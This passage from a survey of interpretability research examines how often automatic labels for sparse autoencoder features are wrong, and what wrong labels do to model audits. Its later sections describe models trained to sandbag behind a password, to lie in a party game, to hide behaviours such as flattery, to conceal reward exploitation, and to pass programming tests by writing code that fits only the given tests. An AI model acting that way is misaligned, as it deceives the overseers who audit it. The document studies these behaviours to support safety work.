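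| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, no filter, run by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering method trained for each concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement over the scores AxBench reported. Over their own unfiltered run, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. The filtered average also seems to leave out the concepts whose features failed the filter, whereas the other methods had to handle all of them. The filter is still worth using because it needs only one short run per feature, but a prompt worked about twice as well for getting a model to write about something.

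Features that pass the filter may still need very different amounts of steering. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) selected features related to refusing harmful requests, applied a similar output filter, and measured how strongly they had to steer each feature to make the model refuse 10 percentage points more often. Features with many close neighbors in the dictionary tended to need less steering. In most of their tests on Gemma 2, the correlation between the required strength and a feature's average cosine with its 50 nearest decoder directions was between −0.29 and −0.55. The correlation was weaker in Llama 3.1, at about −0.2. The study covered only refusals, and its keyword test often missed them.

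Khan and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that steering with a feature also pushes the model along every similar direction. If that is right, a strong effect may belong to a group of features, and a successful steering test supports a label's effect claim but not its identity claim. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing only the features most strongly correlated with a behavior is not the best way to steer, and that adding similar features that share the concept could improve the selection.

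### Which method for which purpose

For detecting a concept in text, the best feature labels come from activating examples, with the promoted tokens as additional evidence if available. A projection alone is a poor basis for a detector, especially for MLP features, where projection labels failed the input test about 80% of the time or more.

For steering, the wording of the label matters less than the choice of feature. An output score can narrow down the candidates, but the researcher still has to amplify the remaining features and read the results. If the researcher needs a written description of the effect, TokenChange is a somewhat safer choice than projection, mainly because of the results for Llama 3.1.

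The choice of method for surveying a whole dictionary depends largely on how much computation each one takes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that, for all the neurons of Gemma 2 2B, projection takes about 140 times less computation than collecting activating examples from Neuronpedia's 3.2 million tokens. They estimate that TokenChange takes even less, but that can't be right for a survey, because TokenChange processes 1,024 tokens for each feature, whereas all features share one run through the corpus. Beyond about 3,100 features, TokenChange therefore takes more computation than the corpus run, and for a dictionary of 16,384 features it would take about five times as much.

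Projection gives a first overview with the least compute, and for Gemma 2's residual stream its labels scored only 6.5 points below those from activating examples on the input test. For the other SAE features, the gap was between 12 and 36 points. When activating examples already exist, as they do on Neuronpedia for many open models, adding the projected tokens to the explainer's prompt takes very little extra compute. This raised the input score by 6 to 10 points in the three of the table's four feature groups that have published results for this pair of methods on Wizwand's pages, and by about 6 points in the fourth.

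## How often labels are wrong, and in what ways

A label produced by any method can be wrong in at least seven ways, and the table gives an example of each. Four of the examples come from tests of Llama 3.1 by Ronge and colleagues, who also found the coffee feature that is active on "coffin". The others come from the SAEExplainer study by He and colleagues ("Hates"), Arad and colleagues ("primary") and McCann ("plural nouns").

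| Error | Label | What the feature does |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | "words related to coffee" | of the coffee terms in the test, only "frappuccino" and "arabica" activate it |
| Too narrow | "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | it is also active on exposure in photography |
| Invented | third-person verbs ending in "-s" | it is active on "Hates" in film titles |
| Surface form taken for meaning | the word "Morocco" and related concepts | it is active on "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
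| No single meaning | "climate change and its impacts" | it is active on 96.67% of all tokens |
| True of the inputs but not of the effect | "primary" | steering with it makes the model repeat "school" |
| True but shared | "plural nouns" | 100 other features have the same label |

A label can have several of these errors at once. The feature in the second row probably responds to the word "exposure" in any sense. If so, the explainer mistook the word for one of its meanings, which made the label too narrow. Naming a feature about arch bridges "prague" is another kind of invention, which happens when a fixed list lacks the right word.

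### Too broad and too narrow

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of these two errors for neurons in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 XL in OpenAI's project, drawing 300 at random from those with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which they counted as the best 0.6% (another count of the same data gives 0.3%). To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences, then calculated the share of these that activated the neuron. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the explanation covered them.

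On average, more than a third of the examples that fitted an explanation did not activate the neuron (precision 0.64), and the explanation missed half of the tokens that did (recall 0.50). One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this group, explanations with higher simulation scores were no more accurate (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 had scores between 0.8 and 1, and this narrow range weakens the result as evidence against the score.

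The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero, so an explanation that fitted only the strong activations would have had low recall. But the explanations tested were those with the best scores, and the average explanation was probably worse.

For SAE features, researchers have mostly complained that labels are too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warns that a quick look at a feature's activations can suggest explanations with good recall but poor precision. It measures both for simple token patterns, which a program can check, and leaves the precision of English explanations to future work. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also describe automatic explanations as overly broad. The difference from GPT-2 may arise because a neuron often has several meanings, some of which a short label leaves out, whereas an SAE feature can be so specific that a short label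 covers too much.

A label can also be too broad because the feature itself has gaps. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how reliably features respond to texts like those that activate them. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 activating excerpts and had it write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. The prompt didn't include a label, so a bad label can't explain a low score. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

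Most of the features tested in an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those responded to at most a fifth. With only ten texts per feature, chance may account for some of the 82, though it can hardly explain the 23. A feature that responds to 70% of similar texts would respond to five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time.

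To check that the new texts were similar, annotators rated a mixture of texts without knowing their sources. They judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% of real activating examples. The failures therefore seem to come from gaps in the features rather than from problems with the generated texts.

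Larger dictionaries had more of these gaps. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with about a million. One known cause is that a general feature can be inactive where a more specific one is active. For example, a mathematics feature may not respond to algebra because the dictionary has a separate algebra feature. The label "mathematics" would then fit every activating example but still be too broad. Average sensitivity across all features would probably be lower, because Tian and colleagues left out features that were too rare or that needed more context than a short excerpt. In the largest SAEs, these were 79% of the features.

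### Spelling, phrasing and typical words

Explainers often describe a topic when the feature responds to the form of words. The "coffin" and "Morocco" cases both involve spelling. The coffee feature is in layer 29 of 32, where the model is about to choose its next token, so a feature for the beginning of a word wouldn't be surprising there. But the Morocco feature is in layer 18.

Another feature in layer 18 has the label "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It is mainly active after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison", and is not active on the word "coffee" by itself. The label presumably names common drinks because many of the explainer's examples were about wine and coffee, but the feature depends more on the phrasing.

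A similar confusion may affect the "reasoning" features that Ma, Liang and colleagues tested to see whether they respond to typical words. Using a simplified mathematical model, they show that an SAE might learn such features because a sparsity penalty can favor simple, stable cues over the more varied content that occurs with them.

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and give no error rates, so their work doesn't show how common failures are. They also found good labels, such as one about regret, mourning and sadness that fitted both the feature's activations and its effect on the output. They argue, reasonably, that even a few easily found failures are a cause for concern if people want to rely on the method for safety.

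### Bad labels and bad features

When a label fits badly, either the label or the feature may be at fault. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four scores to tell these cases apart:

- clarity, whether texts that a language model writes from the label activate the feature more strongly than ordinary texts do;
- responsiveness, whether ordinary texts that contain the concept activate the feature more strongly than those that don't;
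- purity, whether the strongest activations occur only on texts with the concept;
- faithfulness, whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept more often.

Clarity and responsiveness both use the formula

|2p − 1|

where p is the probability that a text with the concept activates the feature more strongly than a text without it. If the label is useless, p is one half and the score is 0.

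The pattern of scores can suggest what is wrong. One feature is active on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". Texts about belts in general don't activate it, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are high, because the ordinary texts that activate the feature do contain the word. A more precise label would fix this. Another feature's label names its main concept correctly, but purity is low because unrelated texts also activate the feature strongly. Puri and colleagues treat this as a sign that the feature has several meanings.

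Low purity can come from an incomplete label rather than a bad feature. Their own definition allows a feature to have several unrelated meanings as long as the label lists all of them. A feature with two clear meanings and a label for only one would have low purity, and adding the second meaning to the label would raise it.

They also compared labels from different methods on an SAE for Gemma 2 2B:

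| Source of the labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Token projection | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Activating examples with improved prompts | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The improved prompts raised the first three scores, so part of the shortfall in Neuronpedia's labels came from the labeling. Better explainers also raised purity, from 0.35 with the very small Llama 3.2 1B to 0.70 with Llama 3.3 70B, but GPT-4o reached only 0.73. Much of the remaining shortfall is probably due to the features or the short label format, and a better explainer may not reduce it.

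The judge, GPT-4o mini, is a further source of error. When GPT-4o rated a concept as clearly present, GPT-4o mini agreed only 79% of the time.

*DECODE* used human judgment to separate the two kinds of fault. Kim and colleagues had three interpretability researchers sort the 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with the help of a classifier. For each feature, the researchers could see activating examples, explanations from three language models and several automatic scores. They first looked for pairs of features that split one concept arbitrarily, then decided whether the explanations fitted and, if not, what had gone wrong. Each researcher made 138 to 168 judgments in about two hours, and the classifier, trained on these judgments, sorted the remaining features.

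| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 (51%) | 7,567 (46%) | 7,319 (45%) |
| No coherent pattern in the examples | 7,123 (43%) | 7,369 (45%) | 7,613 (46%) |
| Explanation misses a surface pattern | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Explanation misses the context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Concept divided arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

By this count, between 84% and 89% of the failures are features with no coherent pattern, and explainer errors account for bad labels on only 5% to 9% of all features. If that is right, better prompts would fix few of the bad labels, and researchers would have to train better SAEs to fix the rest. The figures for missed surface patterns are much less certain, since the highest is 17 times the lowest. One expert said that surface patterns are easier to overlook than patterns of meaning.

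An incoherent feature can easily get a good score. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' sorting of the features with that of fixed rules based on automatic measures. The rules classified 58% of the incoherent features as well explained and recognized only 10% as incoherent, while the experts recognized 67% to 87%. As with the BERT illusion, an explainer can give a clear label to a direction that has no meaning of its own.

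These recognition rates come from a reference set of 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. One of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 labeled the set independently, and the researcher made the final decisions. The experts' agreement with the final labels was fairly low. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with the F1 score, averaged over the five categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The three experts scored 0.37 to 0.41 individually and 0.62 combined.

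The classifier was the weakest part. The experts' judgments scored between 0.60 and 0.65, but the labels the classifier derived from them scored only 0.23 to 0.29. More than 99% of the entries in the table come from the classifier. The reference set consists largely of features the system had picked out as ambiguous, so the classifier may do better on the whole dictionary, but nobody has measured this.

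The share of well-explained features also depends on a cutoff. Features with an average score below it automatically counted as failures, and Kim and colleagues set the default cutoff so that the two groups would be roughly equal in size. So a result of about one half is not very surprising.

The finding that most failures are incoherent features is more solid, because all three experts reached it independently. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features with several meanings, or with a clear effect but confusing inputs, might belong in separate categories. Some of the roughly 7,000 incoherent features may therefore have a definite function that the activating examples don't reveal.

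Features that are active on nearly every token are a more extreme case. Ronge and colleagues list six with an activation density above 90%, including the one labeled "climate change". That feature might still be strongest on texts about the climate, since the density includes even the weakest activations. But anyone who inferred from the label that the feature is usually inactive would be badly wrong.

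### Right about the inputs, wrong about the effect

Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4's explanations could identify neurons that affect the model's answers. They copied neuron activations from one prompt to another. Suppose the model reads "The year after 2023 is", but some of its activations are replaced with those from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

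They used tasks of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. In each layer, they chose a set of neurons in one of three ways: by the score of an explanation that mentioned the concept, by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept, or at random. On most tasks, choosing by explanation was no better than choosing at random. It did better than random on numbers, but still far worse than choosing by activation. The layers therefore contained neurons with the right effect, but choosing by explanation did not find them.

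Using neurons as the unit also limited the result. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as expected.

SAE features seem to do better, but not by a wide margin. In FADE, the average faithfulness was about 0.01 for neurons of Gemma 2 2B and 0.17 for SAE features. The score is

(highest share − share with the feature off) / (1 − share with the feature off)

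where each share is the proportion of continuations that contain the concept, and the highest share is the best result at any steering strength. If 10% of continuations mention hospitals with the feature off and 25% do at the best strength, the score is 0.15 / 0.90, or 0.17. The comparison with neurons isn't quite fair. For neurons, Puri and colleagues multiplied whatever activation was present, whereas for SAE features they used multiples of the highest activation they had seen.

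Whether a label looks right can also depend on how strongly the feature is steered. Ronge and colleagues tested a tennis feature with the prompt "My favorite sport is". The model wrote about baseball without steering, about soccer and basketball at a low strength, and about tennis only at twice that strength. A test at the low strength alone would have counted the label as wrong.

The opposite error also occurs, where a label describes a feature's effect better than its strongest activation. One feature with a label about weight loss activates most strongly on the marker that opens every text, which has nothing to do with weight. But when Ronge and colleagues steered with the feature, the output matched the label.

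### One label for many features

A label can correctly describe a feature's inputs and effect and still fail to distinguish it from other features. McCann calls this descriptive collision and measured it in labels that researchers had written by hand for features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. The 722 features had 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", was used for 101 features.

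McCann also expresses this in bits. Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average, which leaves 2.85 bits, equivalent to guessing among about seven features after reading the label.

The figure of 82.1% probably overstates the problem for a typical dictionary. The "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 layers and two models, so stating the model and layer would distinguish many of them. Judging by its most common labels, the collection also concentrates on a few points of grammar, such as number and gender, where repetition is likely. But some labels clearly left out useful information, since the researchers had noted separately that particular "plural nouns" features were active in algebra or in scientific texts.

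The study covers only human labels. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often, but has not tested this. Counting identical labels might well miss these collisions, because explainers vary their wording. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features in Llama 3.1 whose labels mention coffee, and only three of those labels were identical. The three features with identical labels were in different layers and differed in both their activations and their effects.

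Features with different labels may not differ in the way the labels suggest. Layer 18 has five coffee features, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label and measured the activity of all five features on every set. The feature with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five sets. The sets are small, so this is rough evidence, but a reader couldn't have used the labels to choose the right feature.

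A label can also hide an arbitrary division between two features. One of the experts in the DECODE study found a feature that is active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has its own feature. The second feature's label, about references to "state", is accurate but doesn't show this split. Such cases seem rare, at most 0.3% of features by the experts' totals, but the experts examined only pairs of features with fairly similar decoder directions.

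To measure whether a label identifies its feature, McCann proposes a discrimination score. For a feature f, one takes the k features that are active on the most similar set of texts. For each such neighbor g, one collects pairs of texts, where t⁺ activates f but not g and t⁻ activates g but not f. A judge J reads the label of f and estimates how likely each text is to activate f. The score is

average over the k neighbors of the share of pairs with J(t⁺) > J(t⁻)

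Suppose f responds to emergency rooms and its neighbor g to maternity wards. The label "hospitals" fits both features' texts equally well, so the judge's score would be about 0.5. With the label "emergency rooms", it would be close to 1.

McCann estimates that using eight neighbors with four pairs each would take about 32 times as many calls to the judge as a single detection score. There are no results for the method yet. McCann also suggests an alternative that takes less compute, which is to divide the detection score by the number of features with the same label. This would cut the score for "plural nouns" by 99%, even for a feature that is the only one of its kind in its layer. It would also treat two labels that differ by a single word as different labels.

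### Why there is no single error rate

The studies use different definitions of error. Huang and colleagues tested whether a label fits all of a feature's activations and nothing else, Tian and colleagues tested whether a feature responds consistently, and McCann tested whether a label is unique. A feature can pass any one of these tests and fail the others, so their percentages can't be added or averaged.

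Whether a label is wrong can also depend on how one reads it. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations for GPT-2 contain the phrase "related to". The explanation "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not include pasta. Another describes punctuation at the end of sentences, "specifically periods", and it isn't clear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for explanations. That would make errors easier to count, but many people couldn't read the labels.

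The samples aren't representative either. Huang and colleagues tested only high-scoring explanations, Tian and colleagues left out rare features, and Ronge and colleagues looked for failures. DECODE covers a whole dictionary, but only one, from one layer of one model.

Clarity scores vary with the dictionary and the layer. For Neuronpedia's labels in FADE, average clarity fell from 0.43 in an SAE with about 16,000 features to 0.29 in one with about 65,000. Puri and colleagues suggest that features in larger dictionaries are more specific and so harder to put into words. For neurons of Gemma 2 2B, clarity was 0.44 in layer 12 and 0.67 in layer 20, although the researchers had tuned their prompts on layer 20.

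Finally, there is no set of correct labels to compare with, and neither automatic scores nor published labels can replace one. Korznikov and colleagues showed that partly random SAEs can score nearly as well as normal ones. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels for features of Llama 3.1 8B from the features' directions. On features left out of training, the best model's labels had an average simulation score of 0.456, compared with 0.433 for Neuronpedia's own. The difference is small, but it suggests that some of the published labels are wrong or imprecise.

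## What wrong labels do to an audit

An audit that relies on labels starts either with a search of the labels or with the labels of the features that are unusually active on a suspicious response. The next step is to raise or lower some of these features, and the last is to write down what the model does and why. A wrong label can lead to a different error at each step:

| Step | Typical error | How a wrong label causes it |
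|---|---|---|
| Searching the labels | missed behavior | the relevant feature has a label about something else |
| Reading the labels of active features | false alarm | an unrelated feature has a label that sounds suspicious |
| Intervening on a feature | failed fix | the feature doesn't control what its label describes |
| Writing the finding | wrong cause | the finding explains the behavior by a concept that the feature doesn't represent |

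If the search misses the right feature, the auditor may intervene on a wrong one, see no change in the behavior, and mistakenly conclude that no feature controls it.

### A search for deception

Suppose that a dictionary has 16,384 features and that ten of them track deception by the model. The labeler gives seven of the ten (70%) a label that mentions deception. It also wrongly gives such a label to 0.2% of the rest:

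0.002 × 16,374 ≈ 33

A search for "deception" then returns 40 features, of which only 7 are right, and misses 3 others. The numbers are invented, but something similar happens whenever few features in a large dictionary concern the behavior. The labeler is right about deception for 99.8% of all features, yet more than four out of five search results are wrong. For half of the results to be right, the rate at which unrelated features are labeled "deception" would have to fall from 0.2% to about 0.04%. In a dictionary four times as large, with the same ten deception features, the search would return about 131 wrong features, and only 5% of the results would be right.

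The wrong results are fairly easy to deal with, because at five minutes per feature an auditor can check all 40 in under three and a half hours. Finding the three missing features would mean checking the other 16,344, the work the labels were supposed to save. If the model's deception depends mainly on one of those three, the auditor may see that the seven correct features are inactive and report that the model is honest. A search also can't find features that have no label, such as the roughly 4,000 missing from Goodfire's published list.

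The 33 wrong labels do more harm when the auditor starts from a response. If a response activates 50 features, and these are more or less a random draw from the dictionary, the chance that at least one of them has a wrong deception label is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 10%

An auditor who read the labels for 100 honest responses would therefore see a false sign of deception in about ten of them.

### Lies that deception features missed

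*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features with deception labels are active when a model lies. The researchers wrote a transcript of a party game in which the model plays the secret leader of one team, who can win by posing as a member of the other. The transcript stops when the other players ask the leader which team it belongs to. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

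Of the Gemma 2 features examined, all with automatically written labels related to deception, only feature 5665 ("secrecy in interactions") was reliably active during the lies. Others, such as 14971 ("deception and betrayal") and 6442 ("deception and manipulation"), were inactive in most of the examples, so an auditor who monitored only those would have missed most of the lies.

Researchers tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by steering it with Goodfire's SAE. They tested more than 100 features labeled as related to deception, and none stopped the lying. The model had the role of "Slugmaster", and it kept saying it was a Snail even with the feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" at its lowest or highest setting. Steering with a feature labeled as being about bananas did stop the model from mentioning them, so the tool worked, at least for an ordinary topic.

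DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be inaccurate, or that the SAE may not capture whatever makes the model lie. The labels may also be accurate but describe texts about deception rather than lies by the model itself. Checking whether the same features activate on stories about liars would help distinguish these explanations. The model may also represent a lie in a game differently from a lie to a user. The researchers call their findings preliminary and tested some of the 38 models only a few times.

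In a second experiment, the researchers used no labels. They gave models 149 prompts about insider trading and compared the SAE activations for responses that made the illegal trade with those for refusals. The two groups separated fairly clearly, which the researchers see as a sign that unlabeled activations can help assess risk. But the features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data". The activations may only show whether the model placed an order, not whether it was deceptive. With about 65,000 features and 149 prompts, some features will also differ by chance, so the result needs to be tested on new prompts.

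### Reading the labels of active features

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) looked at what auditors might see if they read the labels of a model's most active features. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during a test. The researchers examined two models, Cedar and Oak, which project members had trained from Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. They did this analysis after an auditing exercise, when they already knew both models were sandbagging.

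Some of the most active features of Cedar and Oak on the tests had labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal. The original Llama model had fewer such features near the top and more for step-by-step reasoning, so the labels could count as weak evidence of sandbagging. But the original model's most active feature on the tests had a misleading label, about the assistant explaining why it can't fulfill an unethical request, although the tests had produced no explicit refusals. The feature was not among the top 20 on ordinary chat prompts, so it even seemed specific to the tests. Taylor and colleagues point out that auditors who saw this feature in a suspect model might have taken it as evidence of sandbagging.

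Feature 17006, "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", sounds like a good match for a model that gives wrong answers on purpose. In Cedar it was more active on the tests than on ordinary chat, especially compared with the original model. But the difference between the two models appeared only after the researchers shifted Cedar's activations so that both had the same median on the chat prompts. The feature's activity was also only weakly related to how much Cedar sandbagged, and it was not among the most active features, so an auditor reading the top of the list would not have seen it. The analysis didn't include steering, so it can't show whether any of these features contributes to the sandbagging. The researchers say they are "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped the auditors.

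In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much labels help on a larger set of models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools. In one setup, the agent could also read the labels of the 50 strongest features at each token of 50 general prompts. Another language model first removed the tokens whose labels had no common theme.

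Without any special tool, the agent found the hidden behavior in 35.5% of runs. The SAE labels helped little for any type of model. The best tool, which used a second language model to write many texts for the audited model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

The labels did help with one model, which was biased against the regulation of AI. They raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. Labels about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. With each of three other tools, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs.

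Even an appropriate label may not be enough. In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. One of its active features was labeled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is closely related to this behavior. But the auditing agent asked only general questions about puzzles and programming, and it missed the cheating. Better labels would not have prevented this error, though Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such evidence.

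AuditBench doesn't measure how accurate the labels are, so it can't show how many of the failures were caused by wrong labels. The setup may also have hidden useful features, because general prompts may not trigger a behavior that occurs only in special situations, and the filter for a common theme could discard a token if one or more of its labels are wrong.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues had four human teams audit one model that exploited flaws in its training reward and was trained to conceal this. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the teams found the hidden objective. The exercise covered several auditing methods, so its success is evidence that they can work together, but it doesn't show that the SAE or its labels were essential.

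### Interventions that depend on a label

Templeton and colleagues gave an early example in which using a feature's label to find a fix seemed to work. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it can't do, and it output a false claim that it had. Just before this answer, feature 284095 was active, which they interpreted as representing internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they raised the feature to twice its maximum, the output included the word and an explanation that the model couldn't forget information. However, raising a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer, so the first result doesn't show whether the false claim had more to do with a conflict or with a lack of honesty.

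The choice of words matters even more in a study of whether models claim to be conscious. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing, then asked it whether it was subjectively conscious. As they did so, they steered it with SAE features from Goodfire whose labels were about deception or roleplay. In each trial they chose two to four of these features at random and either suppressed or amplified them all. The model said it was conscious in 96% of the 50 trials with suppression and 16% of the 50 with amplification.

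Berg and colleagues found that amplifying roleplay features made claims of consciousness less common. If the claims were roleplay, they should have become more common, so the researchers suggest that the models may be roleplaying when they deny having experiences. They don't conclude that the models are conscious, but their suggestion still depends on the features' labels. The experiment shows that these features affect the answer, but inferring that the denials are dishonest also requires assuming that the features control honesty.

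To support this assumption, they ran the same interventions on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model's truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and suppression did better in 28 of 29 categories. This is evidence that the features influence more than answers about consciousness. It is weaker evidence about honesty, because a model can repeat a misconception without lying. Both scores also come from the steered model, so amplification may have made the answers worse without suppression making them better than usual.

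DeLeeuw and colleagues' party game gives a more direct reason for doubt. One of the six features that Berg and colleagues show individually is labeled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". It is probably the same feature that did not stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying about its team in the game, since both studies used Goodfire's SAE for that model. Both results can be correct, because the prompts were very different and Berg and colleagues combined several features. But a feature that controlled deception in general should have had some effect on the lies in the game.

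Another of the six features is labelled as maintaining a role by concealing an artificial nature. Suppressing features like these might mainly change how the assistant describes itself, for example by removing the usual statement that it is only an AI. That would explain the answers about consciousness without any change in honesty. Berg and colleagues argue that the steering didn't weaken the model's training in general, because it had little effect on how readily the model produced violent or sexual content, and led to no claims of experience after other prompts. They acknowledge that they can't fully rule out a general weakening.

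They also raise the possibility that the model imitates human descriptions of experience without representing this as roleplay. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that this is what happens. If so, the deception features would have nothing to respond to, even if the claims of consciousness were pure imitation.

Steering with a feature can have effects far from what its label suggests. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a similar feature in another model, Qwen3-1.7B, with the working label "AI self-disclaimer". The texts that activate it most strongly typically begin by saying that the speaker has no personal thoughts or emotions. But steering with it can lead the model to write about contemplation, introspection and the nature of thought. Anyone who suppressed it to remove disclaimers might also change how readily the model discusses consciousness.

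### Bird names that improved a classifier

Names can still be accurate enough for a useful intervention. Rao and colleagues tested this with Waterbirds, an image dataset for classifying birds as land birds or water birds. In the training images, every land bird is on land and every water bird is on water, so a classifier can label them correctly from the background alone. The test images also include land birds on water and water birds on land.

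The researchers trained a classifier on features named by vocabulary lookup in CLIP, using only five features for each of the two classes. They then removed every feature whose name was unrelated to birds. For comparison, they instead removed only the bird features.

| Test images | All features | Only bird features | No bird features |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| Land birds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
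| Water birds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| Land birds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Water birds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |

Keeping only the bird features improved accuracy most where the background was misleading, and lowered it by less than two percentage points elsewhere. Without the bird features, the classifier was wrong about most birds shown against misleading backgrounds, as expected if it now relied on the background. The names therefore led to a correct diagnosis and a successful fix.

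This is an easier case than deception. The names only had to separate birds from backgrounds, so it would hardly matter if a feature for ducks were named "goose". With at most ten features, a person can also look at the images for each one. The classifier adds up the features directly, so removing one has a predictable effect. The test images also have known answers, which show that the fix only partly worked. Accuracy for water birds was still 20 percentage points lower on land than on water, perhaps because some features with bird names also respond to water.

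### How applied work uses labels

In the finance paper *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025) searched Neuronpedia's labels for phrases such as "credit risk related" and "gender bias awareness" to find features of Gemma models. They also built a filter for biased language in loan decisions, which calculates the share of active features that are related to bias. They identified these features using made-up biased sentences. In their examples, the filter flagged three sentences with shares of 36% to 41% and passed two with 25% and 28%.

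All three flagged sentences mention women or mothers, and neither of the others does, so the features may respond to any mention of gender, whether or not the sentence is biased. The 25% share for a sentence about income and debt also suggests many of the features aren't specific to bias. A simple check would be to test the features on unbiased sentences about women.

The same paper uses two finance features to decide when a model should look up documents before answering. The text describes feature 15354 as "financial news related to the stock market", but the table gives that label to feature 14291. The two have similar average activations, so the mistake might make little difference to the system, but a reader can't be certain which feature the researchers meant to use.

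*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), a later paper with the same main title, treats labels more cautiously. Tatsat and Shater trained a classifier to predict from SAE features whether an AI agent needs a tool, such as a calculator or a database, for its next step. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, the classifier was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 81.8% for one trained on the raw activations. They accept the lower accuracy because labeled features are easier to inspect, but they call the labels "brief interpretability anchors" rather than definitive names.

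Four of the five most important features for GPT-OSS have labels about numbers or measurements, and the fifth has a label about legal and formal language. Numbers may well be a sign that an agent needs a calculation or fresh data, but the classifier might also raise a false alarm whenever a prompt contains many numbers. Setting the ten most important features to zero changed 4 out of 10 classifier decisions. As Tatsat and Shater note, this shows that the classifier uses these features, not that the agent does. Someone who reported the labels as the agent's reasons for calling a tool could easily name the wrong cause.

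In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) test their labels more thoroughly. Their detectors, which classify texts as written by a person or an AI, use only features whose label has a simulation score above 0.7. The researchers compute this score from predictions for 50 whole documents instead of single tokens. On one set of unfamiliar texts, discarding the other features left the best detector's F1 score at 92.2%, but lowered the score of a detector that used existing SAEs without further training from 88.9% to 80.9%.

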